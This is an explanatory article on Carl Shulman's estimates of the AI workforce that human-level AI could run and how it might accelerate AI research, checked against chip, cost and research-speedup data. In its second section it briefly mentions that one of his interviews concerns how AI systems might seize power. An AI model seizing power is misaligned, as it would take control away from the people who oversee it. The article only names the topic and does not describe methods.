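# Carl Shulman's estimates of the AI workforce that follows human-level AI

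## What Shulman claims and what he assumes

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies what would happen to science, industry and politics if AI could do all the work that people do now. He studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University, and he writes a blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He argues that the computers used to train an AI as capable as a human worker could afterwards run millions of copies of it. He reasons that a workforce this large would first make AI research much faster and then let the whole economy double in months.

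Shulman made the argument in two long podcast interviews. Dwarkesh Patel published the first in two parts in June 2023. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* contains nearly all of the reasoning about workers, research and growth, and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* is mostly about how AI systems might seize power. Shulman returned to the subject a year later on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, which Wiblin and Harris published on June 27, 2024, covers the economics, and the second part covers government and society.

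Shulman's estimates are spoken, with rounded figures and many phrases like "something in the vicinity". He says, for example, that a very large computing cluster could run "tens of millions, hundreds of millions" of human-scale minds. Such figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The closest thing to a written version is a report and mathematical model by Tom Davidson, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Shulman says Davidson's work grew out of his own earlier work.

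The 2024 interview appears to be Shulman's latest full statement of the argument. He later became director of research and a part-owner of the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had turned an essay on the future of AI into an investment strategy (Goldman, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, 2025). The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and returned in August with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, 2026). Shulman has therefore had a financial stake in AI progress, though he had been thinking along these lines for about 20 years before the interview.

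Shulman makes three linked estimates. He first estimates how many human-equivalent workers the stock of computers could run, where one human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that matches the output of one full-time person. He uses that number to estimate how much faster AI research would go. He then estimates how quickly an economy of AI workers and robots could double. This last estimate depends only partly on the one for research, because Shulman also expects growth from duplicating workers and machines.

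### Why a trained model comes with a workforce

Training produces an AI model by running a computer program that processes a huge amount of text or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good. A company does this once for each model, on thousands of chips over weeks or months, and the result is a file. Inference means running that file to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. One running copy needs only a small part of the computing power that training needed, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies.

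To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that training a model takes as much computation as one copy would use in a thousand years of work, and that a cluster of chips completes the training in one year. The cluster performs a thousand copy-years of computation every year, so once training is over it can run a thousand copies at the same time.

Human workers can't be copied like this. A child has to learn everything from the beginning, whatever the parents know. As Shulman told Patel, nobody can plug a child into a fibre-optic cable and get a productive adult. Brains grow by cell division and form partly random connections, so each is different, and none has a port for loading another's knowledge. Manufacturers make chips that are identical apart from tiny imperfections, so a file that works on one chip works just as well on another.

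Copying the software costs almost nothing, but the chips are expensive, so the supply of chips limits the size of the workforce. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers. The chips used for training become available when the training run ends, but their owner may prefer to start training a larger model, and Shulman expects some of the computing power to go to such training.

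### The best humans as the benchmark

Shulman defines human-level AI as a system that can do everything a human worker can, without major weaknesses. He compares it with the best people in each field rather than the average, because AI can be copied. Top skill is scarce among humans and takes decades to acquire, but if one AI model has it, every chip running that model can perform at the same level. He told 80,000 Hours that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour and that a few earn more than $1,000. Moving the benchmark from the first group to the second makes each AI worker ten times as valuable, regardless of how many chips there are.

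He also counts advantages that no human has. An AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times the hours of a normal job, with constant attention to the task and with training material that a person would need millennia to read. Wages can double and then quadruple as people go from high school to university and graduate degrees. Shulman thinks a million years of schooling could plausibly raise wages to 4, 8 or 16 times those of a typical graduate-degree holder, but he dismisses the idea of 10,000 times. His case for growth needs only models at the upper end of human ability, because a second factory with a second staff adds output even if extra intelligence no longer does.

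Patel raised a good objection to counting heads. A million human researchers include hundreds of exceptional ones, while a million copies of one model all have the same ability, and if that ability is ordinary, the number may not matter much. Shulman answered that more effort had brought faster progress in fields such as solar power and the human genome project, and that he saw no reason for the returns to drop sharply at today's scale. But those efforts relied on human researchers, whose talent varied in the way Patel described. The benchmark does answer his objection, because identical ability is not a problem if every copy matches the exceptional researchers, but it requires a demanding assumption about the AI.

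### "Population" as a lower bound

Patel also asked whether Shulman literally pictures a million copies of one researcher thinking about the same problem. Shulman called that "definitely a lower bound model" and said he often means an "effective population", the number of people needed to get the same effect.

Shulman expects the owners of the chips to find better uses for them than running identical copies of one model. In board games, a programmer can reach the same playing strength by using a bigger network or by running a smaller one more times per move. Up to a point, the bigger network takes less computing power. Shulman would therefore put some of the computing power into fewer, larger and more capable models, which would act as researchers and managers and hand easy tasks to models perhaps a hundredth of their size. Owners could still run identical copies, so a sensible owner should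 do at least that well.

The count is therefore a lower bound only if each copy can do the job. The true figure can fall below it if the models turn out to have a serious weakness, or if the work needs something besides thinking, such as laboratory time or materials.

### Why full human-level AI comes late

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Shulman thinks it must begin before AI reaches human level, because a system with every human ability plus the advantages of a machine is already "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

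Shulman looks for the time when AI begins to contribute about as much to AI research as the human researchers do, raising their output by 50 or 100 percent. An office machine that raises productivity by 0.1 percent makes little difference. Weak systems could reach that level through quantity. Thousands of calls to a mediocre model might add up to one worker, for example by taking a majority vote among many answers or by searching more deeply through possible solutions. AI systems could also write far more practice problems for training than any human staff could.

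Shulman conceded to Patel that quantity does not always make up for quality. A self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate is close to worthless, because insuring it would cost far more than it saves in drivers' wages. He expects this kind of problem to shrink as AI systems get better at catching their own mistakes.

Shulman's counts of full human-level AI workers describe a late stage, by which time research would already have been speeding up for a while. A better measure of when this speedup begins is how much AI adds to the output of AI researchers.

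### Why he expects such AI at all

Much of Shulman's case rests on how fast the inputs to AI were growing when he spoke in 2023. He cited the research group Epoch for three doubling times: about six months for spending on large training runs, about two years for the computation a dollar buys, and less than a year for software efficiency. Together these determine how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so doubling the software's efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware. In one year, spending contributes about two doublings, computation per dollar about half a doubling, and software at least one. Three and a half doublings multiply effective compute by about 11.

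Shulman thought investors could keep funding larger training runs for some time. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 50 to 100 million dollars. Shulman was sure that a billion-dollar run would follow. He believed that existing chip factories could support a 100-billion-dollar run, but that a trillion-dollar run would need new ones. Each run has to look profitable to whoever pays for the next. The potential return is very large, because the world pays 50 to 70 trillion dollars a year in wages.

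To turn this growth into a probability, Shulman asks how much computation it might take to create human-level AI. At the low end, he is confident that the amount a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute would not be enough. The high end is a brute-force rerun of evolution, which did produce intelligence once. That may have been a freak accident, a worry Shulman has written about with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he considers it minor, partly because octopuses became clever along a separate line of descent. In the 2000s he spread his probability roughly evenly over the many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the two ends, with some weight at 10^25 operations, some at 10^30 and some at 10^35.

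Suppose R orders of magnitude of computation remain, and human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each. An expansion that covers k of them then has a k/R chance of reaching it. Shulman estimated in 2023 that the current expansion would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years, which gives a chance of about one half. He then raised that estimate because language models were improving so quickly. The current expansion is unusually fast by historical standards. In Epoch's data, the computation used to train AI systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, with slightly more than half of that growth in the 58 years to 2010 and the rest since then.

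The even spread is a judgement, and the estimated chance depends on it. If the expansion covers 5 of 10 remaining orders of magnitude, the chance is one half. If the upper end is ten orders of magnitude higher, the same expansion gives a chance of one quarter. The method also depends on researchers finding the right algorithms once they have enough computation to experiment.

Biology is his other source of confidence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei, and her results suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to learn, which Shulman likens to a larger model with more training. He says other animals kept small brains because a long period of learning is seldom worthwhile for animals that are likely to die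 early. If half of a species dies every three months, only one animal in 1,024 survives a 30-month childhood. Language and technology made longer learning worthwhile for humans. AI developers don't face this problem, since the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to its length.

This is decent evidence that scale can do a great deal once the basic design works. It leaves open whether today's neural networks already have what a chimpanzee's brain has, and Shulman himself says that animal brains still learn more efficiently than AI models. He gives weight to the fact that, over about 15 years, he saw critics name one supposedly fundamental limit of neural networks after another, and many of those limits disappear as the models grew.

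### His odds, and what happens if the expansion fails

In the 2000s Shulman expected human-level AI by around the middle of the century. In 2024 Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, asked him how likely it was that a transition like the one he describes would happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years, or by about 2044. Shulman answered "more likely than not". He was unsure whether better software alone could drive the explosion or whether it would also take many more chips, but he was more confident that growth would be rapid either way.

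Speaking to Patel in 2023, he placed an outsized share of that probability in the following ten years, because the current expansion can happen only once. Companies can move money, chip factories and physicists into AI until little is left to move. If 100-billion-dollar training runs then fail to produce systems that can drive AI research, and software progress stalls too, further progress depends on the ordinary growth of the economy and the population. A budget that doubles every six months grows tenfold in about 20 months, while the same increase takes about 116 years at the 2 percent a year that Patel took for the economy as a whole.

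## Counting the workers that the compute can run

Shulman estimates the size of the workforce if the expansion does lead to human-level AI. He multiplies the number of chips by the number of human brains each chip can match in computing power, by the extra hours an AI can work, and by how much more its skill makes each hour worth. He has given three such counts, starting respectively from the yearly output of chip factories, the cost of a training run, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

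### Forty workers per chip

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that existing factories make tens of millions of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, each year. He said that with software as efficient as a human brain, each GPU would do the work of "40, maybe more" existing workers, and a research workforce of tens of thousands would grow to hundreds of millions. At 40 workers per GPU, ten million GPUs would do the work of 400 million workers.

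Shulman's figure of tens of millions was too high for AI chips at the time. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip when Shulman spoke. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the world's stock in late 2023 was only about 2 million H100 equivalents. Shulman may have included chips for video games, which were then a large part of Nvidia's business. His figure has since become realistic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over the latest year. At that rate, manufacturers would sell more than 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026.

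Shulman doesn't break down the 40, but we can reconstruct it by multiplying two factors from other figures he gives. The 168-hour week gives a factor of about four. Software engineers' pay gives a factor of roughly ten, since he says typical engineers can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and the best ones millions.

The factor of four is fairly safe. When an AI worker has to wait for an experiment to finish, the chip can run another copy, so the chip sits idle only if there is too little work.

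The factor of ten is weaker because it relies on pay as a measure of output. The best engineers earn so much partly because there are few of them, and an additional one would add less if there were already millions. Some also earn it by making many other people more productive, and an organisation can't consist entirely of such people. Without this factor, 10 million chips give 40 million workers instead of 400 million.

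Current models don't yet justify any bonus for skill across a whole job. In November 2026, Epoch's staff tried six models, including the top two on Epoch's capabilities index, on their own work tasks. None met the standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### One chip, one brain

The calculation also treats one chip as one brain. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an H100 has close to the computing power of a human brain. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second, which is also a common estimate for the brain. The brain's figure is very uncertain, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity a computer would have to reproduce. One chip would match ten brains if the true figure is 10^14, but only a tenth of a brain if it is 10^16.

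Chips also rarely run at full speed. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, and assumed that they reached 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. That allows about 10^25 calculations a day, roughly the number that 100,000 brains would perform at 10^15 calculations a second each. On these figures, matching one brain takes four or five chips.

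Memory is another problem, because an H100 has much less of it than a brain and can't hold a very large model. Shulman's answer is to spread the model across, say, 1,000 chips, which together have enough memory. They are also far faster than one brain, so they can run the model thousands of times as often. The average is still about one brain per chip, although a single chip couldn't run a worker on its own.

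This works for the model itself, which all the copies share. But each copy also needs memory for its own task, such as the documents it has read so far, so the total grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI notes that when a model writes with a long text in memory, memory speed usually limits it more than calculation speed. Shulman's answer is therefore less convincing for long projects than for short questions.

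Newer hardware has reduced the problem. Li used an index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

### The computers from one training run

Shulman's other 2023 estimate, tens to hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, is based on a training run that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He didn't show the arithmetic. In 2024 he put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. At that price, $300 billion buys 10 million chips, or 10 million brain equivalents, the bottom of his range.

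Several of his other assumptions could raise the number:

- He expected the models to be smaller than a human brain, because training equivalent to a million years of education would let a smaller model do the same work. At a tenth of the size, 10 million chips run 100 million workers.
- He thought that very long production runs might cut the capital cost of chips by a factor of ten, so the same money would buy 100 million.
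- Working around the clock turns 10 million brain equivalents into 40 million full-time workers, before any bonus for skill.

Shulman also doesn't say whether the cost of the run means buying the chips or renting them. If a chip lasts four years and the run takes six months, rent would be about an eighth of the purchase price, and $300 billion would rent 80 million chips. He compared a $100 billion run with the yearly revenue of Nvidia and of TSMC, the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, which suggests that he meant buying.

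Buying computing power costs more than the chips alone. The largest AI data centre in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, $300 billion buys 6 million H100 equivalents.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a similar number in 2022 by counting calculations instead of dollars. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The training computers could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

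Karnofsky's 10^14 is a tenth of the central estimate in his source, a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI from comparisons with the brain. At the central estimate of 10^15, the compute used for the same training run could run about 30 million copies. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions as a whole would give a higher count, but at a later date. He thanks Shulman for discussing the post, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

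Actual training runs are still far below 10^30 calculations. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. At 10^15 calculations a second per copy, that is enough to run about 16,000 copies for a year.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeats a definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay. Under that definition, the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, and the model works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 20 to 200 million people, so his range overlaps with Shulman's, even though his figure sounds lower. As a thought experiment, he also asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

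AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, gives a similar figure. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, equivalent to about 50 million at human speed. The copies would use only 6 percent of the company's computing power, but the forecast depends on large gains in software efficiency before then.

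### The energy ceiling

Shulman's largest count is an upper limit for a much later economy. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 percent of that would give each of 8 billion people about 1.25 million watts, which he rounds to a million. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers become as energy-efficient as brains, each person's million watts could power 50,000 brain equivalents.

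He values this labour at more than $50 billion a year per person. His own inputs give 8,760 hours at $100 an hour, or $876,000, and 50,000 times that is about $44 billion. He apparently rounded the $876,000 up to a million before multiplying. The valuation uses today's wages, but Shulman expects the price of mental work to collapse when there is so much of it. The figure measures how much work the computers could do, and nobody's income would rise by that amount.

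Present hardware uses far more than 20 watts per brain equivalent. The data centre with 700,000 H100 equivalents has a power capacity of 1.1 billion watts, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100 equivalent. With that hardware, a million watts per person would run about 640 brain equivalents instead of 50,000. That would still come to about 5 trillion worldwide, so energy doesn't limit the size of the first AI workforce the way the supply of chips does.

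### Models that think at length

All these counts assume that one worker needs roughly one brain equivalent or less. Since late 2024, however, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

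If each worker needs 100 brain equivalents, the 10 million chips in Shulman's training run can support 100,000 workers instead of 10 million. Even with the full multiplier of 40 for hours and skill, those workers do the work of only 4 million people.

Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. An AI worker that runs on 100 chips, each priced at $50,000 and lasting four years, costs about $143 an hour before electricity, which is more than the $100 an hour Shulman uses for skilled labour. A company would then have little reason to run millions of these systems right away.

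Shulman allowed for something like this when he told Patel that thousands of calls to a weak model might equal one worker. If each of a thousand calls took a full brain equivalent of compute, 10 million chips would supply only 10,000 workers, though calls to weaker models would probably take less. He was describing the period before full human-level AI, so the objection is most serious for the early part of his forecast.

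Still, the 100-fold penalty needn't apply to every task or last long. Ord points out that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy one. Developers can also train a new model to give directly the answers an older one reached only after long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, improved this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find good moves, then learned to find them with less searching.

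Epoch AI has replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. According to its *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. At that rate, falling prices offset a 100-fold increase in cost in less than two years. But the high cost returns whenever developers move on to harder tasks that take even more reasoning. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

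There is some direct evidence of how much computation an AI worker needs. In its 2025 estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI compared GPT-5, then the company's leading model, with people in two ways. Both use tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, which makes 80 million workers if every token is worth the same.
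- On software tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by the research organisation METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate the daily output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. That is about 15 workers per chip, compared with the four that Shulman gets from longer working hours alone, without any bonus for skill. The same data imply that GPT-5, at 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, did a day's worth of the METR tasks with 6 to 360 times less computation than a brain would use in eight hours at 10^15 calculations a second.

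Long reasoning doesn't make AI workers need more computation than a brain equivalent on tasks like these. But the count covers only work that GPT-5 could do, and no amount of computation would have let it do the rest of a person's job. The 100-fold penalty is most plausible for tasks that a model can barely do.

### Chips, spending and agents in 2026

By late 2026 the hardware was approaching the scale that Shulman had described. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the AI chips manufacturers will have shipped between 2025 and the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at the same time with the most capable current models. With cheaper models the number could be nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Li and Bye based their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI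 chips manufacturers can make.

This matches Shulman's "tens of millions, hundreds of millions", but it covers three years of production worldwide, while he was talking about the computers used for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. An agent is also not equivalent to a human worker, since the best models still fall short of an employee on some tasks. Delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle at first.

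Spending has reached the level that Shulman's training run requires, although no single run costs that much. Together, AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, according to Li and Bye. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

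## Estimating how much the workers speed up AI research

Shulman estimates the speed of research from the number of workers using what he calls an input-output curve, which shows how much extra research effort each further doubling of performance requires. He thinks people underrate the idea. He told Patel that he had done an early version of the analysis about ten years before, mostly with data from Intel and other large chipmakers.

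His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues. According to Shulman, computing power per dollar rose a millionfold over the period they studied, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about 19.9 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so computing power per dollar doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of computing power per dollar took about 16 percent more effort than the one before.

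The paper's figures are close to this, though they measure transistors on a chip rather than computing power per dollar. The number of transistors grew by about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, or about 400,000-fold in total, which lowers the ratio to 4.5. Shulman said "four to five", and thought the ratio had fallen somewhat as chips approached physical limits.

The economists took their data as evidence of diminishing returns. Chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same yearly percentage gain, and the number of human researchers can't keep growing at that rate. But if computers do the research, a millionfold gain in computing power also supplies a million times as much labour, while the work needs only 18 times as much. One doubling of performance doubles the number of researchers but makes the next doubling only 16 percent harder, so the next one takes 58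 percent as long. Shulman adds that this holds only if computing power can replace every input the research needs, because any input it can't replace eventually becomes the bottleneck.

When Patel asked for a precedent for this kind of feedback loop, in which output feeds back into its own inputs, Shulman's closest analogy was the long history of human population growth. Farming fed more people, who then invented more. Larger connected populations also seem to have progressed faster, while isolated Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques. The analogy supports the idea of a feedback loop but is little help in estimating its speed. Part of the modern acceleration also came from a rise in the share of people working on inventions, which can't continue indefinitely.

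### Why software leads

Shulman expects AI to speed up both chip design and software, but he thinks software matters more at first. If AI did the work of a million chip designers instead of the 10,000 or so at Nvidia, the designs would improve quickly. But only chips made afterwards would benefit, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip.

Shulman starts from software progress that doubles effective compute every eight months. When AI doubles researchers' productivity, the doubling time falls to four months. The improved AI then helps more, and the doubling time falls to two months and then one. He assumes that each doubling takes 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last.

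These numbers are not quite consistent. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that each doubling takes 30 percent more work than the last. Each doubling then takes 65 percent (1.3/2) as long as the one before. The doublings take 8, 5.2, 3.4, 2.2 months and so on, for a total of 8/(1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. To get 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise the effective workforce 2.6-fold. Shulman does expect "a doubling or better", because larger and smarter models add to the gain from extra copies.

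The early terms of the series are informative. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take about 23 months, compared with 80 months at a steady eight months each. The series can't continue indefinitely, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 23 months. Shulman accepts that software gains eventually run out, after which progress depends on better chips or more of them.

The evidence for the 25 to 35 percent range is thinner than the evidence for chips. Shulman cites *Are models getting harder to find?*, a study by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators, and says the number of people working on AI software doubles over several years. If it doubles every three years while software doubles every eight months, each software doubling takes only 17 percent more effort, so his range is cautious by comparison. But he concedes that some of what looks like software progress came from having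 more chips, which let researchers run more experiments and train larger, more efficient models. With a fixed stock of chips, that part would disappear.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the report that grew out of Shulman's work, models AI as taking over tasks gradually instead of assuming that it does all the research from the start. In his model, AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute rises. Some of those tasks are in hardware and software research, so automating them raises effective compute faster. Tasks still done by humans limit total output.

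Davidson, who worked out Shulman's reasoning in the most detail, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He gave a 25 percent chance that this would take less than a year, a 50 percent chance that it would take less than three years, and an 80 percent chance that it would take less than ten.

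Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research nonprofit. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth considered what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Progress accelerates if a doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of software efficiency. Shulman's figure, with each doubling 30 percent harder than the last, corresponds to 2.6 doublings. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. At that value, each doubling is 78 percent harder than the last and takes 11 percent less time. Their range includes values below 1, at which progress slows down.

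They still estimate about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. One reason is that their calculation starts with a large jump in research speed when the AI workforce arrives, whereas Shulman's series starts at the human pace of eight months.

### Star researchers and leftover tasks

Patel suspected that a few people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, produce most of the breakthroughs. They spend their days managing people and thinking of ideas, so a coding assistant saves them little time. And if an organisation can go only as fast as its slowest part, automating everything else speeds it up little.

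Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in this, and agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee. The work people still do limits the speedup. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the other half as before, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent, research goes ten times as fast, and it can't go any faster until AI takes over some of the last tenth.

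That calculation keeps the mix of tasks fixed, but Shulman replies that the mix would change. For example, more of the progress would come from practice problems, which AI can write in huge numbers. Researchers at leading labs also told him in 2023 that AI barely helped in their own speciality but saved them time on coding outside it, which left more time for the hard parts.

The history of computers gives some support to Patel's side. Computers now do billions of times more arithmetic than human clerks did, without producing billions of times the value, because arithmetic is useful only in combination with other work. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that to rise to a full doubling or more as computers learn to do the other work too. Bottlenecks of this kind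 would therefore delay the gains, and the stronger they are, the more of the speedup would come at the end, when AI can do the last remaining tasks.

### Experiments need chips

Shulman points out that AI could also run faster than people. A research community that thinks at 100 times human speed has a century of thinking time each year, and he asks whether human researchers could have solved today's algorithm problems in a century. But if an experiment takes two weeks on a cluster of chips, a faster thinker still has to wait two weeks for the result. The AIs doing the research also run on chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

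This was a smaller problem in the period Shulman's data cover. He told Patel that salaries at a lab like DeepMind had until recently cost more than the computing power for experiments, though this was changing quickly.

Suppose research speed is proportional to labour raised to a power *a*. Doubling the labour then doubles the speed if *a* is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.4, or 1.32, if *a* is 0.4. If each doubling of software is still 30 percent harder than the last, it takes 1.3/2^*a* times as long. The table starts with an eight-month doubling, and its last column shows the effect of going from 10,000 researchers to 10 million, an example from 80,000 Hours.

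| Exponent *a* | Speed when labour doubles | Time for ten software doublings | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00× | 23 months | 1,000× |
| 0.7 | 1.62× | 36 months | 126× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 56 months | 32× |
| 0.4 | 1.32× | 75 months | 16× |
| 0.3 | 1.23× | 103 months | 8× |

At 0.4 the doublings barely speed up, taking close to the 80 months they would take at a steady pace. Below about 0.38 each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI workforce keeps doubling. The real threshold is probably higher, because the 30 percent comes from years when labs were also adding chips quickly.

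Even with an exponent of 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers would initially make research eight times as fast, cutting the first doubling from eight months to one, although the loop would then fade out. Shulman's series combines two separate questions, whether AI greatly speeds up research and whether that speedup leads to further speedups.

Better software might also loosen the limit on experiments. If a more efficient algorithm lets a lab run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, labour and experiments both double, and the series goes back to 8, 5.2 and 3.4 months. This works if results from small experiments carry over to large models, but it may not work if researchers have to test their ideas at the scale of the largest models.

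In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this with data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labs could substitute labour for computing power fairly easily. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power relative to the size of the leading models, the two became complements, so extra labour was of little use without extra chips. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to choose between these results, and how the loop develops depends on which is right.

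Besiroglu, whose study Shulman cites, co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, with Ege Erdil. In 2025 the two told Patel that they doubted research labour could drive AI progress without more computing power and data. They compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when many things changed together in that period. They still expect explosive economic growth once AI can do most jobs, and they disagree with Shulman mainly about whether a burst of AI research comes first.

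### The speedup at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

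The first step of the loop Shulman described also halves the time needed for a given gain, from eight months to four, although he was describing software alone and METR measured progress as a whole. METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But it is higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

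Outsiders have the weakest evidence on what caused the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Shulman's feedback loop depends on AI causing the speedup, because a speedup from another source wouldn't feed back into research.

A similar speedup has happened before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to models that reason at length. Its later analysis found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others on three measures, but found no acceleration on a fourth. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so its baseline already includes much of this change. But Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025,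 so the switch to reasoning models could still explain some of Anthropic's later speedup.

If METR is right, the gain in research labour must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in training compute also contributes to progress, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally (an exponent of 0.5) and squares the software speedup to get four to nine times the labour. She raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day.

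Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If 12 times the labour makes software progress two to three times as fast, the exponent is between 0.28 and 0.44, a range that includes the 0.38 at which Shulman's series stops accelerating. The true value is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers now face harder problems. On these numbers, AI has sped up research a great deal, but it isn't clear that the speedup will sustain itself. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks it could compound very quickly.

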